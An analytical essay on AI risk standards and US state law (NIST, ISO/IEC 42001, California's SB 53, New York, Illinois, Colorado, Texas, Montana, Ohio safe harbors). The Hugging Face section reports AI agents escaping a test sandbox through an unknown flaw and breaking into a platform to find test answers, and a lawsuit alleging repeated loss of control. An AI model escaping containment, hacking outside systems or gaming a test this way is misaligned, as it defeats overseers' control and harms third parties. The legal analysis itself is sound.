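This is much better than nothing, because the developer can't simply ignore the finding, someone has to take responsibility for the decision, and investigators would have a written record if something went wrong. The ISO requirement to consider foreseeable misuse is particularly useful here, because the danger comes from people using the model for a purpose the developer never intended.

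Measure 2.6 is the closest thing to a stopping rule in NIST's four functions. It calls for a company to demonstrate that a system is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", but under Map 1.5 the company determines that tolerance itself. An earlier part of the framework advises companies to halt development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. It doesn't define how large a risk has to be to count as catastrophic or what sufficient management would be, and companies don't have to follow the advice.

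ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter about procedure but also lets the company set its own limit. Two certified developers could both find the 20-point increase, respond differently, and still conform to the standard. If one had decided beforehand not to release a model that raised the success rate by more than 5 points, it would have to add safeguards and test again, or hold the model back. If the other had set its limit at 25 points, it could release the model once its managers had accepted the remaining risk. An auditor might ask the second developer how it arrived at 25, but the standard contains no number that the auditor could use to reject that limit.

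If the first developer releases its model anyway, an auditor can record that the developer failed to follow its own requirements, and the developer then has to correct the problem and deal with its cause. The developer could avoid this by raising its limit to 25 before the release and documenting the change. ISO/IEC 42001, unlike SB 53, doesn't require it to tell the public.

A general standard can reasonably leave out a threshold, because no single number would suit a hospital, an insurer and a frontier laboratory. Even for biological risks, a fixed limit would depend on the test, since a 5-point increase on a hard task may matter more than a 25-point increase on an easy one. A company that writes down its own limit before seeing the results will also find it harder to talk itself into releasing a dangerous model. But none of this assures a customer or a regulator that the company's limit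 is sensible.

### What holds a company to a standard when no law does

Customers are the most obvious source of pressure, because they can refuse to buy. KPMG Canada (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, reported when it announced its own certificate that business leaders, boards and regulators increasingly want companies to demonstrate their controls over AI. KPMG has an interest in saying this, because it advises clients on how to do so. AWS likewise presents its certificate as an assurance to customers. These companies' decisions to pay for audits are somewhat better evidence than their statements, since they suggest the companies expected to gain, but they don't show that any of them would have lost a contract without a certificate.

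A purchasing department interested in certification can require it, either by accepting bids only from certified suppliers or by writing the certificate into a contract. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2025) runs a public register of accredited certificates, and companies can feed its data into their supplier-management software, where they could quickly notice a lapsed certificate. But only a few hundred organisations in the world are certified, so a buyer who insisted on ISO/IEC 42001 today would rule out most suppliers. Few buyers are likely to do so until certificates become more common.

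Losing a certificate harms a company only to the extent that its customers care about the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 provides for suspending a certificate, withdrawing it, or reducing its scope, and a company that stopped running its management system would risk all three. A company that wanted to drop a single expensive practice would have easier options, such as revising its statement of applicability, taking the product concerned out of the certificate's scope, or letting the certificate expire at the end of its three years.

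Like customers, insurers could in principle press companies to get certified, by charging certified companies less or refusing to cover uncertified ones. There is little public evidence so far that they treat ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework this way. Insurance does affect auditors, because ISO requires certification bodies to have insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. An insurer that had to pay for a careless audit would have reason to demand stricter ones.

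A company that lies about following a standard can face legal action even where no AI law exists. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices and has applied it to certification. In 2014, TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the commission's allegation that it had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the yearly rechecks it advertised. A company that falsely claimed to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would run a similar risk.

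Government contractors face a greater legal risk. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not put in place cybersecurity controls that its contracts with the Defense Department and NASA required. The controls came from a NIST publication, which bound the university because it had signed the contracts. A former employee had brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money. Laws like this one are older and broader than any AI statute, and they stay in force if an AI law is repealed. If government contracts required NIST's AI framework in specific terms, the False Claims Act could be used to enforce those terms too.

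Vague claims are much harder to enforce than specific ones. A company's claim to hold a certificate for a named service can be checked against records, but "we follow NIST" is difficult to prove false because NIST lets every user choose which parts to apply. This gives a company worried about liability a reason to prefer the vaguer claim.

Commercial pressure also pushes developers to address some risks more than others. A bank that buys a chatbot will want to know that it protects account details and answers correctly, because the bank suffers if it doesn't. The bank has little reason to pay extra for a test of whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. Most of the people that weapon would harm are not the developer's customers, so they can't put pressure on the developer by cancelling a contract.

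## Laws that hold a company to its own published safety framework

Customers have little reason to pay for safety tests that mainly protect other people, so someone else has to require them. In California, the attorney general enforces *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), under which large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The California Legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public.

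### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

SB 53 applies to a company as soon as it starts training a model above the Act's computing threshold. The fines and some of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that also exceed the Act's revenue threshold.

| Duty or penalty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
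| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments when releasing a model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
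| Provide an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A smaller developer that conceals a serious incident breaks the law, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and can recommend changes to the legislature.

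A framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which an ability becomes dangerous, the review before release, the safeguards the company applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models and its response to incidents. The company must also explain how it manages risks from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight.

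The framework must explain how the company approaches "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Act doesn't name NIST or ISO, and it doesn't require a company to adopt any standard. A developer could probably satisfy this clause by explaining that it had studied NIST's framework and preferred its own methods. But once a large developer puts a specific commitment to a standard in its framework, that commitment becomes enforceable. Suppose a company writes that people who did not build a model will help assess it before release, as NIST's Measure 1.3 recommends. If the company then skips that step, it risks a penalty. Even if NIST deleted Measure 1.3 the following year, the company would still have to keep the commitment until it changed its framework.

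Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. The Act gives the state no power to reject a change or the company's justification for it. The company has 30 days to publish both, so the published framework can be out of date in the meantime. Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing a model that raises novices' success at a bioweapons task by more than 5 percentage points. On 1 March it raises the limit to 25 points, on 10 March it releases a model that scores 20, and on 31 March it publishes the new limit. It must publish a summary of its test results by the day of release, so an attentive reader might notice that the model exceeded the limit still on the company's website. The Act does not specify which version binds the company between 10 and 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the published version does, because otherwise a company could excuse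 almost any breach by claiming it had just changed its framework.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

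- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

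These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027, so the public may learn that an incident happened without learning which company was responsible.

Outsiders usually can't see whether a company follows its published framework, but employees can, and SB 53 protects some of them if they report violations. Workers responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents may tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act, which includes ignoring its own framework. A worker who claims retaliation has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

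A large developer must update anonymous whistleblowers every month on its investigation and share their reports each quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. An engineer who sees a cancelled test but has no responsibility for safety does not get these special protections, though California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation.

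### New York and Illinois

Two other states had enacted frontier laws by December 2026, but neither law was yet in force. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced all of it. The compromise used much of California's wording but kept several of New York's own provisions.

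| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Distinctive feature | Model for the other two laws | A state office that can write detailed rules | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |

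New York gave rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. That could make the law easier to update than California's, since an agency can fill in details without a legislative vote. New York also sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the AI-written news site Machine Herald.

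The Illinois audit addresses the problem that outsiders can't see inside a company. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety, which ISO/IEC 42001 auditors don't need, and must be free of financial conflicts. They assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the Act, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report. However, the Act largely lets the company decide how strict its framework should be. Penalties can reach $3 million per violation, as the local news site Rewind 93.5 reported before the governor signed the bill.

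The duty to publish a framework is more durable because California, New York and Illinois have similar laws. If California repealed SB 53 in 2028, a large developer operating in New York and Illinois would still have to publish and follow one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard. A federal statute could still displace all three at once. The laws also have the same gaps, because each defines a critical safety incident the same way.

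### Does the law reward weak promises?

SB 53 makes a company's promise enforceable but largely leaves the company to decide how much to promise. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly put this plainly, noting that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Critics can argue that such a law encourages companies to promise less:

1. A company can be fined for breaking its framework, but not for having an undemanding one.
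2. The company decides how demanding its framework is.
3. A precise, demanding promise is easier to break than a vague or modest one, and a breach of it is easier to prove.
4. The benefits of making a demanding promise don't outweigh the extra legal risk.
5. Therefore, a company will promise less than it would if its promises were unenforceable.

The first two premises are true by the terms of the Act, with the small qualification that a company must address all ten topics and could be fined for a framework that left some out. But a framework can address a topic without committing the company to much.

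A dispute in February 2026 supports the third premise. Critics accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), a post on an anonymous website, the dispute was over whether the plain language of the framework applied to that model. A promise to use a named safeguard on every model rated "high" would have left less to argue about. But a company writes the framework that a court would have to interpret, and its lawyers have an obvious reason to add qualifications.

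The fourth premise is the doubtful one. A company that publishes a weak framework may embarrass itself in front of customers, researchers it hopes to hire, and legislators who could pass a stricter law. Publication also discourages the company from weakening an existing promise, since anyone can compare the old and new versions and read its justification. This objection is strongest for visible changes, because a newspaper can easily report that a company has raised its limit from 5 points to 25 but will struggle to interest readers in a change from "will" to "will generally".

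Comparing companies should also help. Large developers have to cover the same ten topics, so a reader can check whether one company uses outside assessors and another doesn't. It is harder to compare how strict their thresholds are, because each company chooses its own tests. Companies may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

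Supporters of SB 53 can also point to its ban on large developers misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Under the ban, a developer can't earn a reputation for caution by publishing a strict framework that its staff ignore. But the ban doesn't affect a company that truthfully promises very little. It may even add to the pressure for modest promises, because a company that claims less is less likely to make a false claim. The Act softens that pressure by excusing statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

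The maximum penalty seems too small to make a company rewrite a framework it believes in, or follow one it doesn't. If a stricter framework created a 10 per cent chance of one violation a year, the maximum penalty would add an expected cost of $100,000 a year. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws probably influence both decisions more.

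When a rule required British companies to report quarterly, few of those that began reporting because of it gave full figures. This gives some reason to expect vague safety frameworks from AI developers when a law holds them to what they publish. But those British companies had not published quarterly reports before, so their incomplete figures don't show that the rule made anyone's reporting worse. For AI developers that already had detailed frameworks, the danger is that lawyers will remove commitments the companies used to make.

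Even so, a modest promise that a company keeps can protect people better than an ambitious one that it abandons when a competitor is about to launch. So if SB 53 leads companies to promise less, the public won't necessarily be less safe. But counting violations would be a poor way to judge the law, since it could increase compliance with frameworks while making them less demanding.

SB 53 also creates a weaker incentive around internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that, in general, if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring the framework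 to explain how the company assesses these risks, but the company still decides how thorough to be.

Legislators have also considered regulating the release decision directly. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the original RAISE Act, and the amendments removed it. Such a rule would let a court judge the decision to release a model, as well as whether the company followed its own framework. But neither the developer nor the state would know exactly what counted as unreasonable until a court ruled.

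### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model found a previously unknown security flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

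This seems like the sort of event a frontier safety law should bring to light, but Arnold and Llerena argued that OpenAI might have had no duty to report it under the California definition or its copies in New York and Illinois. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as death, injury or enormous property damage. The fourth requires both deception of the developer and a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the known facts did not clearly establish either. A state would often need a detailed report to decide whether a case met those conditions, but under the Act it gets one only if the case meets them.

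California officials agreed that the incident fell outside the law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen SB 53. A stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which may be part of why the company wants one.

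The attack does not prove that SB 53 as a whole is useless. The law's reporting rule and framework rule are separate, so an incident that is exempt from reporting can still result from a company's failure to follow its framework. But the state would have to learn of that failure another way, such as through a subpoena, a whistleblower or the company's own announcement.

### California v. OpenAI

California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, its business arm. It makes four main allegations:

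- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without enough monitoring, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped.
- The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and by OpenAI's own account the company learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later.
- OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own internal policies.
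- OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation, although it admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites a section of the Civil Code, dating from 1872, that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. The caption does not cite SB 53, but the state could still use that law to support its case, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the violation of another statute. The two cited laws are not specific to AI companies and also apply to businesses such as paint manufacturers and car dealers.

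The state alleges that OpenAI ignored its own policies. This closely resembles a breach of SB 53, but the state did not lead with that Act. One possible reason is that an internal policy isn't necessarily part of the published framework. A more likely reason is that SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. A court can order a company to remove a danger under nuisance law and forbid a practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

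Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's $1 million, but a court may count violations in the thousands. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, calculated at $1,250 per violation under this law and a related one on false advertising. It is unclear whether the state could count a comparable number of violations in OpenAI's case.

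OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The first point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. But it answers only part of the complaint, because other companies' breakouts don't show whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate or its public assurances were true. The court has yet to decide whether California's allegations are correct.

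### Why general law survives the repeal of AI statutes

If California had repealed SB 53 in October 2026, the attorney general could still have sued OpenAI in November for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public. Legislatures rarely repeal laws against public nuisance and deception, because those laws also protect people from many other businesses. To free AI companies from them, legislators would have to vote for a specific exemption, which is harder to defend than repealing a new and complicated AI law. SB 53's duties are also "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer can't defend itself against a nuisance claim merely by showing that it complied with SB 53.

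Florida, which is not among the three states with frontier laws, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, including minors. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability a company may have to pay for harm even if it was careful.

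Negligence law can also require more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer sued for negligence could therefore still lose even if it shows that its rivals tested their models just as loosely.

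Charity law gave California another way to influence OpenAI, because a nonprofit founded the company and the state attorney general oversees charitable assets. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had secured concessions, including one that safety would be a priority. This approach is much less general than nuisance or consumer law, because a developer that had always been an ordinary company would have no charitable assets for the state to protect.

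General law is durable partly because it is vague, but that also makes it hard to plan around. California's nuisance law, for example, doesn't specify how many questions a bioweapons test should have. Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, and they later agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. An AI company can't be certain which approach a court would take.

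These lawsuits also tend to come after something has gone wrong. That may be acceptable when a company can compensate the victims, but no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Once the possible damage exceeds what a company owns, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful. A duty to test before release is more useful for such risks, even if the company designs the test.

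Repealing SB 53 would also make general consumer law slightly less effective. Consumer law punishes a company for misleading people about its safety practices, but it doesn't normally require the company to describe them. Without SB 53 or a similar law elsewhere, a developer could take down its framework and replace it with a general statement that it cares about safety. A prosecutor would then find it much harder to show that the company had broken a promise.

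## Laws that reward following a standard

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they approach outside standards, but it gives them legal credit for following one only under its rule on incident reports. Colorado, Texas and Ohio have passed laws that do offer credit, so a company covered by one of them can tie the same practice to both a standard and a statute. How much the credit helps depends mainly on which of four legal devices the legislature chose.

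### Four devices and the burden of proof

| Device | What following the standard does for a company | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory duty | Keeps it within the law, because ignoring the standard is itself a violation | The state or claimant proves that the company did not follow the standard |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Leads the court to assume that it was careful | The company proves that it met the condition for the presumption; its opponent must then show that it was careless anyway |
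| Affirmative defence | Excuses it even if it broke the law or caused harm | The company proves every element of the defence |
| Factor to weigh | Gives it evidence that it behaved reasonably | Nobody has to prove compliance with the standard; the opponent still has to prove that the company behaved unreasonably |

Suppose an employer's hiring software rejects too many older applicants. The employer followed most of NIST's framework but never had outsiders review its tests. If a statute made the whole framework mandatory, skipping the outside review would break the law. If complete compliance were an affirmative defence, the employer would lose that defence. But if the framework were only one factor for a judge to weigh, the judge could decide that the employer's own testing was good enough for a business of its size.

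Nevada requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of the card industry's data security standard, according to *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It also shields businesses that comply from damages after a data breach, unless their own gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. The AI laws of Colorado, Texas and Montana don't go as far as requiring anyone to follow NIST or ISO/IEC 42001.

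### "Or" and "and" in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the state's original AI Act, used the other three devices. It required most of the deployers it covered to run a reasonable risk-management programme. What counted as reasonable depended on the latest version of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, and on the deployer's size, the uses of its systems and the sensitivity of its data. The standards were therefore one factor among several, so a 60-person firm could argue that it needed a simpler programme than a national bank.

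A deployer that met all its duties under the relevant section of the Act, and any rules the attorney general added, was presumed to have used reasonable care. Those duties also included yearly impact assessments and notices to consumers, so an employer with an excellent NIST programme would have lost the presumption if it forgot the notices. The presumption probably protected companies less than it sounds, because in most lawsuits the side alleging carelessness has to prove it anyway. The main effect would have been to make the attorney general produce evidence that a company had been careless despite meeting all those duties.

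The affirmative defence was harder to qualify for. A company had to discover its violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and then cure it. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one that the attorney general had designated. The Act required the company to prove all of this.

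It isn't clear whether the legislature meant to write "or" in one clause and "and" in the other. Read literally, the second clause still required an employer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to prove that it complied with NIST's framework. Since NIST sets no pass mark, the parties would have had to argue about what compliance meant.

Both protections applied only in enforcement actions by the attorney general. A rejected applicant could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law, and the employer could not have used the Act's presumption or defence against that claim. No court interpreted these clauses, because the legislature replaced the Act before it took effect. A comparison by the think tank FPF (2026) shows that the replacement dropped both protections. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that companies will still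 use standards to show reasonable care.

### Texas and Montana

Lawyers disagree about what the Texas safe harbor requires. DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile as a safe harbor in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats that compliance as a condition that applies when a company finds its own violation through a risk review.

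The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* supports the narrower reading. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers a violation in one of four ways: through feedback, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review process. Only the internal review route requires the defendant to substantially comply with NIST's profile or another recognised framework. A company can therefore escape liability without following any framework if it finds the violation by attacking its own system in a test. Even perfect compliance with NIST's profile does not protect a company under this clause if it first learns of the violation from the attorney general.

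The Texas defence is also looser than Colorado's in that it covers a defendant that "discovers" a violation, with no mention of curing it. Another provision gives companies 60 days to fix a problem after the attorney general notifies them, but on a literal reading, a company could still find a violation in a test, leave it unfixed and escape liability. A court might well reject that reading.

The Texas Act names the Generative AI Profile rather than the main framework it supplements, an odd choice for a law that also covers loan-scoring software. A lender could presumably rely on the main framework as "another" recognised one. The Act also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they followed any standard. This presumption seems to add little, because the Act's prohibitions for private companies mostly depend on intent and don't include a duty to take care.

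Montana's Right to Compute Act requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk-management policy that "considers" the latest version of NIST's framework, an ISO standard or another recognised framework (*Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system*, Montana Code Annotated, 2025). The framework is only a factor, so a company may reject most of its recommendations after considering them. The company doesn't have to write the policy until after it has deployed the system. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the duty.

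Montana's law mistakenly cites ISO/IEC 42001 as "ISO/IEC 4200", and ISO 4200 is an unrelated standard for the dimensions of steel tubes. A court would almost certainly correct the mistake, but it suggests that nobody checked the reference very carefully.

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the bill originally required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control of the infrastructure and return it to humans within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement and kept the less specific one about the policy. A power company can comply with Montana's Act today without being able to switch off the AI that runs its grid.

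### The older laws in Ohio and Tennessee

The AI clauses resemble an earlier group of laws on cybersecurity and privacy. Ohio passed the first in 2018. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business an affirmative defence to tort claims (suits over wrongs such as negligence) alleging that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the business must create, maintain and comply with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 family of information-security standards. The right scale for the programme depends on the size of the business, what it does, how sensitive its data are, what security tools cost and what it can afford.

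Blank Rome's *Ohio’s Data Protection Act* notes that the company has to prove its programme meets all the requirements. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* points out that this may be difficult because many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A company that wants to rely on the defence would be wise to collect its evidence long before a breach.

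Tennessee's privacy law has a similar defence with an easier test. *Tennessee Code Title 47. Commercial Instruments and Transactions § 47-18-3314* (FindLaw) requires a written privacy policy that reasonably conforms to version 1.0 of NIST's Privacy Framework "or other documented policies, standards, and procedures" meant to protect consumers' privacy. Legislators added the alternative before they passed the bill, according to the law firm Mintz (2023). It is broad enough that a company might argue that its own documented procedures qualify. To use the defence, the company must also give consumers the rights the law grants them, such as access to their data.

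Ohio's safe harbor is more durable than Colorado's protections were because it is a defence against tort claims, which existed long before the statute. Colorado's protections worked only against claims under the AI Act itself, so repealing the Act removed both the liability and the reward for following NIST. If Ohio repealed its safe harbor, businesses with poor security could still lose negligence cases, and a business could still point to its use of a recognised framework as evidence that it had been careful.

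### Did Ohio's law improve security?

There is little evidence on whether Ohio's law led businesses to improve their security, and no published study seems to have measured this. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) quotes the Ohio legislature's forecast of the law's effects on litigation, which was that it would discourage some lawsuits and help courts dispose of others more quickly. A law review article by Shackelford et al. describes Ohio's approach as a way of rewarding investment in security, but its survey covered organisations in Indiana.

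A good study would be hard to design because businesses located anywhere can use the defence if someone sues them under Ohio law or in an Ohio court, which leaves no clean comparison group. Breaches also rose nationally, from 1,278 incidents in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024, according to a count cited by Quinn Emanuel. A simple before-and-after comparison in Ohio would mostly reflect that trend.

Suppose a business has a 2 per cent chance each year of facing a $5 million tort claim over a breach, and that the defence would defeat such a claim half the time. The defence is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $50,000 a year. The defence alone would justify spending another $20,000 a year to meet a framework, but not another $500,000. On these invented figures, the law would mostly encourage businesses that were already close to a standard, and reward others for what they were doing anyway.

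Crowell & Moring warn that state safe harbors don't remove liability to regulators or under contracts, and don't stop anyone from filing a lawsuit. Iowa's version also requires a business to spend at least as much on its security programme as its maximum probable loss from a breach. Quinn Emanuel expects this to make the law much less useful.

Consumer advocates opposed Ohio's law for a different reason. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* argued that the law lets companies avoid compensating victims if they take some specific security steps, and that it encourages a race to the bottom. The first objection clearly holds for some victims, because an affirmative defence matters only when a claim might otherwise succeed. Whether victims as a group are worse off depends on how many breaches the law prevents, which nobody knows. The governors of Florida and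 West Virginia vetoed similar bills in 2024.

### Which version of the standard counts?

A law can make a fixed or dynamic reference to a standard. A fixed reference names one version, so later revisions don't apply unless the legislature amends the law. A dynamic reference points to the latest version, even if the standard's requirements change.

Fixed references become outdated when the standard is revised. If Ohio had named the 2018 edition of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a business could still have qualified for the legal defence in 2026 with a programme based on a document that NIST replaced in February 2024. Dynamic references avoid this, but a company can lose its protection on the day a new version appears. Some states therefore give companies time to adapt to the new version.

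| State | Version that counts | Time to catch up after a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut (cybersecurity) | The revised version of the company's chosen framework | Six months |
| Ohio (cybersecurity) | The current version of a listed framework | One year |
| Tennessee (privacy) | Version 1.0 of NIST's Privacy Framework, then its revisions | Two years |
| Colorado (2024 AI Act) | The latest version of NIST's framework; no version given for ISO/IEC 42001 | None |
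| Texas (AI) | The most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile | None |
| Montana (AI) | The latest version of NIST's framework | None |

State Senator Joan Hartley told Government Technology that Connecticut chose the shortest period because technology changes so quickly. Tennessee's bill originally allowed one year, but legislators extended it to two. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so in two years a company could release several generations of a model before it had to adopt a revised standard meant for the first.

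The exact wording of these periods also affects how long a business has to conform. Ohio's period starts on the publication date in a "final revision", so a draft from NIST doesn't count. But if a business combines several frameworks and two or more are revised, it has until one year after the latest revision to conform to all of them. If one framework changes in January and another in November, the business has 22 months to conform to the January changes. Tennessee counts two years from "the most recent revision", so on a literal reading, a new revision every 20 months would keep resetting the deadline.

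The AI laws with no grace period leave companies more exposed, because NIST is revising its framework. The phrase "substantially complies" in Texas's law gives a company some room to argue that it still complies in the weeks after a new version comes out. Colorado's defence required compliance with the latest version and had no such qualifier, although the attorney general could have made rules about it.

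### When a standards body can change the law

A dynamic reference lets the author of a standard change what a statute means without a legislative vote. Many state constitutions restrict how much power legislators can delegate, and state courts have sometimes struck down dynamic references on this ground. In 1919 the Kansas Supreme Court rejected a law that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, which a private association could revise.

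A closer modern precedent is *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017). A Pennsylvania law required doctors to rate injured workers' impairments under "the most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. The state's Supreme Court held that the legislature had unlawfully given the association the power to decide how the law worked, with no standards to guide it and no safeguards against arbitrary changes. In 2018 the legislature passed a replacement that named a particular edition.

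A safe harbor is probably easier to defend than the Pennsylvania law. No company has to follow NIST to obey the Texas Act, and those that want the defence can choose another recognised framework or find their violations by testing. NIST is also a public agency, whereas the medical association is private. But NIST is federal, so a state that adopts its future texts still hands a decision to people its voters can't remove through state elections. ISO is a private body, and Texas's Supreme Court held in 1997 that delegations to private bodies deserve closer scrutiny than delegations to public ones. The person most likely to challenge a clause like Ohio's is a data-breach victim whose claim it has defeated.

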